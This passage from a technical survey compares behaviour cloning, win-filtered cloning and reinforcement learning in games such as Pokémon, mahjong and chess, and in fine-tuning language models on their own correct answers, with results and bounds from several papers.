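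One of their methods filters moves instead of games. A critic estimates the value of each recorded move and the average value of the moves the current policy might make. The program copies a recorded move only if its estimated value is above that average. In another version, the program copies every move but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. The researchers found little difference between the versions, but all beat plain cloning at every network size.

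They also entered some of the programs in ranked battles against people. The smallest clone won 140 of 378 battles (37%), and the largest network trained by offline reinforcement learning won 221 of 446 (50%). These two programs differ in size as well as method. The website also gives stronger players stronger opponents, so the win rates understate the difference in skill. The website's own statistic, which corrects for this, puts the larger program's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent at 41–58%, depending on the version of the game.

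Part of cloning's disadvantage came from errors in the data. The logs sometimes don't show which move a player chose, for example when a Pokémon was asleep and could not act. Grigsby and colleagues filled these gaps with an early network's guesses, which the clones then learned to copy. With better guesses, the smallest clone overtook the largest one but still did worse than the programs trained by reinforcement learning. The same correction made no measurable difference to reinforcement learning, probably because the critic could already reject bad guesses.

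The researchers then added millions of records from battles between their own programs. The best program had an estimated 64–80% chance of beating a random opponent and ranked in the top 10% of active players. One program, trained on battles between recent versions of itself using realistic teams, beat the earlier version in 59–64% of battles but did not improve consistently against people. The researchers concluded from its battles that it was playing people as if they were its earlier self. Battles with deliberately unusual teams worked better, because the program could distinguish them from battles with people.

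Grigsby and colleagues also trained a small clone on winners' moves only and reported how accurately it predicted moves. As in StarCraft, the filter halved the training data, so the comparison mixed the effect of copying winners with that of training on less data. They kept the unfiltered clone as a standard opponent for later tests.

### An untested filter in mahjong

In mahjong, four players compete over a series of hands, with hidden information and luck in the draw. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on expert records of mahjong and several other games. According to the paper, the training data contained only the moves of the player who won the game. Xu (2026), in *Text Is the Bottleneck*, repeated the mahjong experiment with smaller models and found that the released code instead kept, for each hand, the moves of the player with the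 highest score at the end of that hand.

These rules can select quite different moves. A player may lead after most of the hands and lose the game in the last one. Scores also carry over from hand to hand, so a player with a big lead can play a hand badly and still be kept in the data. Xu followed the code and did not compare either rule with using all the players' moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering helps.

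Some indirect evidence suggests that the filter does little. Xu compared the moves of human experts with the first choices of Mortal, a strong mahjong program. They matched 81.1% of the time over 153,244 moves by all players, and 81.9% of the time in a sample of 5,000 moves that had passed the filter. The standard error of the second figure is about 0.5 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. The players all came from the top tables of the website Tenhou, so there was less bad play for a filter to remove than in an ordinary collection.

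The replication also compared copying these leaders with copying an expert, Mortal, in the same positions. One version of each language model learned the human's move, and the other learned Mortal's first choice. Each version then played 100 games against three copies of Mortal, with the same deals and seats for both versions. A program as strong as Mortal would have an average finishing place of 2.5.

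| Language model | Copied the hand leader | Copied Mortal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| 2 billion parameters | 3.01 | 2.95 |

Training on Mortal's choices raised agreement with Mortal by 2 to 2.5 percentage points but had no clear effect on the results. A test of 100 games can easily miss a difference of a quarter of a place, so the training might still give a useful advantage.

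### Winners only or all games

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Style-Preserving Policy Optimization for Game Agents*, compared training with and without a win filter, though in a different kind of training. Their programs learned mostly by playing against themselves, and about 5% of the training data came from a weaker bot's recorded games. The standard version used only the bot's successful games, and another version used all of them. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

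| Task | Successful games only | All games |
|---|---|---|
| Mahjong, against the top-ranked bot | 51.1% | 42.3% |
| Finding the exit of a maze | 99.5% | 94.2% |
| Blackjack | 42.8% | 43.6% |

The filter helped in mahjong and the maze but not in blackjack. The filtered blackjack program stayed closer to the recorded bot's style than the unfiltered one did. Because that bot won only 40.8% of its hands, copying it less closely may have been an advantage.

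These numbers do not apply directly to behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues trained on the recorded games with a policy-gradient method, which makes an action less likely if it seems to have lowered the expected return. A clone trained on all games would copy that action, so including the losses could do more harm in cloning than it did here. Each of their programs also learned from a single bot's games, whereas a collection of human games mixes thousands of players, and a win filter does little to separate the strong players from the weak.

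## Cloning expert moves

The result of a game depends on every move by both players, so it carries little information about any one move. An expert who marks the best move in a position judges that move alone. This difference matters most when two moves are close in strength, like the slot machine arms that won 50.5% and 49.5% of the time.

### What one label is worth

To compare two moves by results, a developer can try each one n times and compare the win rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the true win rates, the standard formula for the number of games per move is

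n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With these constants, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For win rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, n is about 39,000 games per move, whereas a reliable expert identifies the better move with one label.

Large differences between moves take far fewer games to detect. In the chess example, where the sound move wins 80% of the time and the blunder 20%, about 7 games per move are enough. Small inaccuracies take many more games to detect, but they still add up. A player who loses one percentage point of winning chances on each of 20 moves loses 20 points over the game.

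The games also have to reach the same position, which rarely happens in chess. In the online games collected for *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), most positions between move 16 and the endgame occur only once. A network can generalise from similar positions, but it then has to detect a one-point difference among positions that differ in many other ways. Filtered cloning does not test whether a difference is real, so the clone also learns differences that are only noise.

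Few experts are perfectly reliable. If three experts each pick the better of two moves 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks it 97% of the time. Asking one expert three times may not help, because the expert may repeat the same mistake.

The proxy gap of an expert's clone has two parts:

proxy gap = [max J − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(clone)].

The first part is the cost of the expert's own mistakes, and the second is what the clone loses by copying imperfectly.

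### Errors that accumulate

A clone's first mistake can take it to a situation that the expert never reached. The training data contain no guidance there, so further mistakes become more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone errs at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

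cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the clone has T chances to make a first mistake, so the probability of making one during the task is at most Tε. The other arises because the clone may then do badly on all the remaining steps. With 1,000 steps and one error per 10,000 steps, the extra cost can reach 100. If each error affected only one step, the extra cost would be 0.1.

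A player can lose a game only once, so in a win-or-lose game the clone's win rate is at most Tε below the expert's. A chess clone that matches its expert on 99% of moves could still have a win rate up to 40 percentage points lower in games of 40 moves, although most deviations from the expert's moves do much less harm.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects expert labels for the situations that the clone itself reaches:

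1. Train a clone on the expert's own games.
2. Let the clone play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each one.
4. Add these labels to the earlier data and train a new clone on everything.
5. Repeat, and keep the clone that performs best in validation.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. ε is the lowest error rate any available policy achieves on the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, so u is small. When a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

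Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned it from the screen image. Copying more of the person's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labelled images per round, the controller never fell off the track. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data didn't show how to escape from one. DAgger's data included these escapes because its clones got stuck during training and the expert labelled those situations.

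DAgger needs an expert that can label new positions throughout training, such as a chess engine. An archive of old grandmaster games is not enough, because it only contains moves for positions that arose in those games. Developers of language-model agents use similar expert corrections, which a later section covers.

#### The 2024 revision

Many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that copying recorded games is inherently worse than questioning the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often wrong. They studied clones that minimise the usual loss, −log π(a | s), on n games by an expert who always plays the same action in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected return is within

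8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

of the expert's, where R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies that the clone could learn. The length of the game does not appear. In a win-or-lose game R is 1, so if the logarithm is 100, then 10,000 expert games guarantee a win rate within 8 percentage points of the expert's, whether the games last 40 moves or 400. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the length of the game, and the bound grows linearly.

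The proof uses whole games instead of single moves. A clone that never disagrees with the expert during a game earns what the expert would have earned, so the shortfall is at most R times the chance of at least one disagreement. That chance is the same in the expert's games as in the clone's, because the two play identically until they first disagree. A clone that rarely disagrees with the expert in the recorded games will therefore rarely disagree in its own. Minimising the log loss makes the chance of a disagreement shrink in proportion to 1/n, however long the games are.

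The classic bound is still correct for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues changed the estimate of how many expert games a clone needs. Their result assumes that the set of policies the clone can learn includes the expert's. The clone must also use the same parameters at every step, as almost all networks do, or the bound grows with the length of the game. If the expert varies its play, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of expert games, though in win-or-lose games it still doesn't depend on length. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method of questioning the expert can improve on the bound for every set of policies.

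Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between clone and expert did not grow noticeably as the task got longer. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where their measurements suggest that longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

Questioning the expert is more useful when the clone cannot represent the expert's policy, because the length of the game can then multiply the error. This may explain DAgger's success at kart racing, since a linear controller probably cannot reproduce a person's steering. Foster and colleagues also built a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A clone of recorded games needs a lot of data to learn the first action, but DAgger can learn the correction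 instead, which takes only a few episodes.

### Experts who see more than the clone

In the Super Mario test, the expert was a planning program that used the game's internal state to simulate the future exactly. The clone had only features of the screen image, so it could not have reproduced the planner's choices even with unlimited data.

A small example shows how this can reduce the win rate. An enemy army is on the left or the right with equal probability. An attack wins if it is on the undefended side and loses otherwise. The player can also lay siege, which wins 80% of the time wherever the army is. The expert can see the army, so it attacks the undefended side and wins every game.

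The clone cannot see the army. Half of the expert's moves are attacks on the left, half are on the right, and none are sieges, so the clone attacks at random and wins 50% of its games. The best policy for a player who can't see the army is to lay siege every time, so the proxy gap is 30 percentage points. Neither more expert games nor DAgger would reduce the gap, because the expert would still choose its moves by looking at the army.

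Copying winners works better here if the recorded players were equally blind. If they chose each of the three moves equally often, sieges would make up 44% of their wins, and the filtered clone would win 63% of its games. If the clone always played its most likely move, it would win 80%.

In a longer game, the expert's clone can also make mistakes based on its own earlier moves. The expert attacks on the left only when the army is on the right, so a clone that has attacked on the left by chance will continue as if the army were on the right, even when it isn't.

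*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a complete condition for when behaviour cloning can match an expert, based on a diagram of which variables influence which others. In the example, the army's position influences both the expert's move and the result, and the clone observes nothing that reveals it. The simplest remedy is to give the expert only the information that the clone will have. The expert would then lay siege, and the clone would learn to do the same.

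### ChessBench: the best move or its value

Chess is a good test of how much a clone loses when it learns only which move is best, because both players can see the whole board and hidden information is a minor problem. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChessBench, a dataset built from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. The engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning from each of about 530 million positions and after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion move values. The labelling would have taken about 24 years on a single processor.

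They then trained networks to predict one of three things:

- **The best move.** The program plays the move that the network considers most likely to be Stockfish's choice. This is expert cloning.
- **The value of a position.** The program looks at the position after each legal move and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent.
- **The value of a move.** The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted value.

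The main comparison used networks with 9 million parameters and labels from 1 million games. The Elo ratings are relative to the clone. In the last column, each network learned from 40 million labels.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
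| Value of a move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |

When all the networks learned from the same games, the one trained on move values did best, but it had about 30 labels per position while the clone had only one, the best move. With equal numbers of labels, it lost its advantage over the network trained on position values. The clone still trailed both by about 250 points, an expected score of roughly 19% against either.

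Ruoss and colleagues' main explanation is that a best-move label discards too much information. Suppose three moves have winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. The label marks the first as correct and the other two as equally wrong, so the clone doesn't learn that the second is almost as good and the third is much worse. It also doesn't learn whether the position is good or bad. The clone agreed with Stockfish nearly as often as the position-value network did, yet played far worse, which suggests that its mistakes were more serious.

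Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. Some of the gap may also come from how the programs choose moves. The clone runs its network once per turn, while the other two run theirs once for every legal move, and the position-value program effectively looks one move ahead.

#### How good the labels were

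Stockfish, the expert being cloned, also made mistakes. It had 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move, and a program that always played the highest-rated move had a tournament rating of 2,711. Stockfish reached 2,935 with a similar total time per position when it could divide that time freely. The teacher was therefore at least 224 points below the best possible play. The largest network, which had 270 million parameters and learned move values from all 10 million games, reached 2,299, 412 points below its teacher. Better labels might not have helped much, since a small network scored 84.0% on puzzles with the original labels and 83.3% when Stockfish had ten times as long to evaluate each move.

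Some errors came from the labels, which recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves had the same value as a mate in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and occasionally drew or lost as a result. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move when the five best moves all had predicted values above 99%. The network also saw only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition.

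The choice of positions mattered more than Stockfish's thinking time. The researchers removed duplicate positions so that common openings would not dominate the data. When they instead trained a small network on positions in their natural proportions, its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

### Search as an expert that improves

ChessBench's expert stays the same throughout training, so a network that learns from it is unlikely to become much stronger than the expert. In expert iteration, the network helps to produce its own expert. DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero both learn chess in this way:

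1. The network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search uses these predictions to explore possible continuations, and counts how often it visits each move.
3. The program plays games against itself, choosing its moves from these counts.
4. The network learns to predict the visit counts and the results of the games.
5. The improved network guides the next search.

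This works as long as the search plays better than the network alone. Ruoss and colleagues' tournament shows how large the difference can be:

| Program | Predicted moves only | Predicted values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's move predictions and 566 to Leela's, so the network still has a much stronger player to copy. The moves it copies stop improving once search no longer finds better moves than the network does on its own.

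Expert iteration avoids two of the problems described above because the training positions come from the program's current games, as in DAgger, and the visit counts show which other moves are worth considering. But playing by predicted values was still stronger than playing by predicted moves in both programs, so more informative labels may not close the whole gap that Ruoss and colleagues found.

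#### Playing without the search

A network trained to copy a search may later have to play without one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes two mismatches that result. First, the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search and may mishandle the follow-up. Second, the training games were played with search, so the network reaches different positions when it plays without it.

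Miłosz and colleagues started with a strong Leela network that chooses each move in a single pass. They let it play against itself without search and trained it on its predicted winning chances and the final results. A penalty discouraged it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. In one version, the network also chose its moves less randomly once the result seemed settled. The table shows the results after 2,000 training steps. The last row shows a copy of the original network that was instead trained on correct solutions to chess puzzles for the same number of steps.

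| Network | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2,400 or higher | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play, ordinary sampling | 94.7% | 62.2% | +17 ± 8 |
| Self-play, less random in settled positions | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 ± 8 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 ± 9 |

After self-play, the network also found 81% of four-move checkmates, up from 77%. The gain in playing strength was small. The highest-rated version scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original, and some of its lead may be luck, because the researchers chose it from versions trained with many different settings. These results do not show how much the two mismatches weakened the network's play, since longer training might have corrected more.

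The self-play training mostly promoted moves that the original network had nearly chosen. Of the positions that the original network got wrong, the second version corrected about 41% of those where the original gave the solution a probability above 30%, and none of the 390 where it gave a probability below 5%. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with rare moves as repeated filtered cloning.

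Expert cloning can go badly wrong even when the labels are correct. The puzzle-trained network solved more new puzzles than any other network in the study but scored only 22% against the original in full games. Miłosz and colleagues blame the choice of positions, which came from a fixed collection rather than from the network's own play. Most positions in a game lack the decisive move found in a typical puzzle.

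### Clones that outplay their teachers

The second part of the proxy gap, J(expert) − J(clone), can be negative. Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter networks to predict human moves in Lichess games. They trained one only on players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300 and the third on players up to 1,500. When the networks nearly always played the move they predicted as most likely, the first two reached ratings of about 1,500, well above those of all the players they had copied. The third did not outperform the players it had copied.

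Averaging explains how this is possible. Suppose three players each face the same three critical positions. Each player knows the right move in two of them and blunders in the third, and each blunders in a different position. A clone of all three gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position. If it samples its moves, it gets two out of three right on average, the same as each player. If it always plays its most likely move, it gets all three right, because two of the three players choose the right move in every position.

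Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling from the average cannot beat the best teacher when every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in each position, because the clone's expected reward is then the average of the teachers' rewards. Lowering the temperature, which makes likely moves more likely, turns the average into a majority vote. This may be why sharper sampling helped the StarCraft clone in the previous section.

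In chess, the vote made a large difference in a few positions. For the network that copied players rated up to 1,000, Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the network's agreement with Stockfish's best move from 23% to 30%.

A majority vote fails if the teachers make the same mistake. If all three players make the same blunder in the third position, their clone will too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third network did not improve on its teachers. They found that players up to 1,500 varied their moves in common positions less than the two weaker groups did. This fits their explanation, though a comparison of three datasets is limited evidence.

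Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the condition more directly with invented facts. They generated texts by simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had their own false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on texts by 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% when it sampled its answers.

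Abreu and colleagues also describe how a clone can beat its teachers without a vote. Suppose one player handles every endgame correctly but only 20% of openings, and another does the reverse. Each gets 60% right on an equal mix. If the endgame specialist supplies 90% of the recorded endgame moves and the other player supplies 90% of the opening moves, a clone that samples its moves gets 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20% = 92% right. This requires players to appear more often in the positions they handle well. If each supplied half the moves in both kinds of position, the clone would also get 60%.

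Neither effect brings a clone of weak players close to win-maximising play. A majority vote can only select moves the players already favour, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Their clone of players rated up to 1,000 was still slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest setting on Lichess, rated about 1,550.

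## Fine-tuning language models on their own correct answers

A developer who has no stronger player to copy can train a program on its own wins. With language models, the developer has the model write several answers to each prompt, checks them automatically and trains the model on the ones that pass. In game terms, the prompt is the starting position, each token is a move and a correct answer is a win. β is the model before training and π is the model afterwards.

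Suppose a model solves a certain prompt in 10% of its attempts. An ideal clone of its correct answers would make each of them ten times as likely and solve the prompt every time, as the earlier proof for deterministic transitions shows, but real training achieves much less.

### Why real gains are smaller

A small sample of answers may contain no correct ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew four answers per prompt in each round of training. A model that solves a prompt 10% of the time gets all four wrong 66% of the time, and the prompt then adds nothing to that round's training set. At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts all fail 37% of the time. A prompt that the model never solves adds nothing in any round, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, note that no version of the training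 algorithm can fix this if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer.

Fitting correct answers closely may teach a model the wrong thing. The ideal clone makes a correct answer ten times as likely as the original model does, which lowers the loss on that answer by ln 10, or about 2.3. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0023 per token. Memorising the answers lowers the training loss far more. If the original loss is 0.3 per token, or 300 per answer, a network that memorises ten answers to one prompt and outputs each a tenth of the time cuts the loss to 2.3 per answer. It then solves that prompt every time but may have learned nothing about other prompts. Stopping training early enough to avoid memorisation leaves a model that still makes mistakes on the training prompts.

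Performance on new prompts matters most, since a developer who only needed answers to the training prompts could store them. The guarantees for filtered cloning don't cover new prompts, where improvement depends on what the model's correct answers have in common and what the network learns from them.

### How much each prompt counts

Suppose a model attempts each of two prompts 100 times, and the filter keeps its correct answers, 90 to the first prompt and 10 to the second. A developer can average the training loss over all 100 kept answers, which gives the first prompt nine times the influence of the second, or average it within each prompt first, which gives the prompts equal influence.

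Let p be the chance that the model solves a given prompt. For newly sampled answers y, the average update from one correct answer points in the direction

E[∇log π(y) | y correct] = ∇p / p = ∇log p.

Pooling counts each prompt in proportion to its number of correct answers, and therefore to p. This cancels the division:

pooled answers: Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p

equal weight per prompt: Σ ∇log p.

Pooling therefore raises the average success rate, while equal weighting raises the average logarithm of the success rate. On the logarithmic scale, an improvement from 10% to 11% counts as much as one from 90% to 99%.

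The same change can raise one objective and lower the other. If the easy prompt falls from 90% to 85% and the hard one rises from 10% to 13%, the average success rate drops from 50% to 49%, but the sum of the logarithms rises because the product of the two rates goes from 0.09 to 0.11. If the developer wants as many correct first attempts as possible, pooling has the right objective, and equal weighting can add to the proxy gap whenever the network has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. If the network can solve every prompt, both objectives have the same optimum. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain average, though they note that the choice may affect how training proceeds.

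Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, falls between the two on hard prompts. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wrong answers get negative weights, so training makes them less likely. The table shows how strongly each method weights an equal gain in p, with pooling set to 1. The GRPO column assumes large groups.

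| Chance of solving the prompt | Pooled answers | GRPO | Equal weight, 16 samples | Equal weight, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 16 samples per prompt, equal weighting cannot give the hardest prompts their full weight, because most groups sampled for them contain no correct answer. GRPO also puts a lot of weight on prompts that the model almost always solves.

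*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what the extra weight on hard prompts achieves. The logarithm can be written as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so raising log p improves pass@k for every k, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The average success rate is only pass@1. With N samples per prompt, equal weighting follows the first N terms of the series.

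The paper's method, MaxRL, gives the correct answers to each prompt the same total weight, however many there are, and then subtracts the average update over all answers to that prompt. If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets a weight of 15/16 and each wrong answer gets −1/16. Because MaxRL also learns from wrong answers, its results are not a pure test of cloning.

The researchers compared the objectives on mazes, training a network of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that follows the average success rate. They then trained a 360-million-parameter language model for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and continued to improve.

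The largest test trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. On four sets of test problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on first attempts. When the models could try repeatedly until a perfect checker accepted an answer, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO.

The advantage may not carry over to other settings. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs together with proofs that a computer can check. In early runs, dividing by the number of successes had no large or consistent advantage over GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Yang notes that these runs were not a controlled comparison.

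### Cloning and reinforcement learning on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues compared filtered cloning with several reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on prompts from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each round used 1,024 prompts. They tuned each method separately and tested the models on Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

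| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT (filtered cloning) | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT, which is plain filtered cloning, achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 84% on LLaMA. It did better than iterative DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and about as well as PPO, which trains a second network to estimate values. These gains are on new problems, so much of what the models learned from their own correct answers transferred.

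RAFT++ makes several updates on the same answers in each round, and the model has already changed after the first. RAFT++ corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and it ignores the token once this ratio has risen too far above 1. This brings the method closer to REINFORCE. The correction added 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on LLaMA, although an earlier section described being able to reuse games without such a correction as an advantage of filtered cloning. Without the limit on the ratio, the corrected method did worse than plain RAFT.

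Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why uncorrected cloning falls behind. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Let x be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and let p₀ be the original chance of solving the prompt. It follows that

p ≥ p₀ × (1 + E[log(π(y)/β(y)) | y correct]),

where the average is over the original model's correct answers. Filtered cloning maximises the right side, a lower bound on the success rate. The bound is exact before training and becomes looser as the model changes. For a prompt solved 10% of the time, the ideal clone makes every correct answer ten times as likely, so the right side is 0.1 × (1 + 2.3) = 0.33, while the clone's actual success rate is 1. For a prompt solved 90% of the time, the right side is 0.995. If a network can't fit all the answers,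 the compromises that most improve such a loose bound may not be the ones that most improve the success rate.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to answers that have become more likely during training, while limiting how extreme the weights can get. Their model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Xiong and colleagues left the competition out of their tests because the results were too noisy.

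Later work has simplified the weighting. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently assigns to it. The change takes one line of code. Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on several difficult tests, but *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found it unstable on some other tasks.

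### What failures add

Training on wrong answers does not always help. The REINFORCE runs in the table gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and they did worse than plain RAFT on LLaMA. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues tried removing different groups of prompts. Accuracy on training prompts rose most when they removed those on which every sampled answer was wrong. On such prompts, REINFORCE makes the sampled answers less likely but has no correct answer to reinforce. GRPO ignores these prompts automatically, because every answer in the group has the same reward. With both all-wrong and all-correct prompts removed, REINFORCE scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA, about the same as GRPO.

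Training on wrong answers for too long on the same data can also ruin a model, because the training objective can always improve by making a wrong answer even less likely, whereas the loss on a correct answer cannot fall below zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that dropping the wrong answers removes this danger but keeps the model closer to the one that wrote the answers. The developer then has to collect new answers sooner.

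In theory, if every answer is freshly sampled from the current model, subtracting the average reward lets the model learn from failures without changing the expected REINFORCE update. It does make the update depend less on which correct answers happened to be sampled. If all four answers to a prompt are correct, for example, GRPO makes no change, but filtered cloning makes those four more likely at the expense of other correct answers. If the model can solve the problem in two equally reliable ways, repeatedly cloning a few answers will eventually eliminate one of those ways by chance.

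This may be why Xiong and colleagues saw variety fall quickly under RAFT++. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always writes the same one. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, but then its entropy settled at a low level, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. When the researchers let tokens become somewhat more likely before the limit on the ratio applied, LLaMA's entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later rounds.

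### Variety and repeated attempts

A model can lose variety in its answers without losing accuracy on first attempts. One model might solve half of its prompts every time and the rest never, while another solves every prompt half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts per prompt, the first solves half of the prompts and the second solves nearly all of them. The second model is also a better starting point for another round of filtered cloning, because it will produce at least one correct answer to almost every prompt.

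Learning from failures does not guarantee varied answers. In the MaxRL experiments, GRPO and RLOO pushed success rates on individual prompts towards 0 and 1. On GSM8K, both had much lower pass@k than the untrained model at larger k. MaxRL kept a wider spread of success rates, and on the larger Qwen3 models it improved pass@k over both the untrained model and GRPO in seven of eight tests.

Cloning can cause the same loss of variety even when all the answers are good, because ordinary training keeps making familiar answers more likely. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) skip the training answers whose loss has fallen the most since the start of training. They tested this on OLMo-3 7B, using existing collections of solutions instead of the model's own answers. On the programming test MBPP+, pass@16 was 78.8%, compared with 74.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but pass@1 was 1.7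 points lower. GRPO training that started from the more varied models ended with a pass@1 up to 3.9 points higher. A developer who plans further training may therefore do better to accept a slightly lower pass@1 after cloning.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts at multiple-choice questions and always gets those right. In the other 70% it guesses among five options and is right a fifth of the time. It answers 44% of the questions correctly, and 32% of those correct answers are guesses. If a clone trained on the correct answers reasons and guesses in the same proportions as those answers, it will score 74.5% on new questions, whereas a model that always reasoned soundly would score 100%.

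Text generation has deterministic transitions, so a guess that was right on a training prompt will be right every time the model repeats it on that prompt. But guessing on a new prompt succeeds only a fifth of the time, so luck matters again. Learning to guess from these successes is like copying attacks that worked because of an opponent's mistake.

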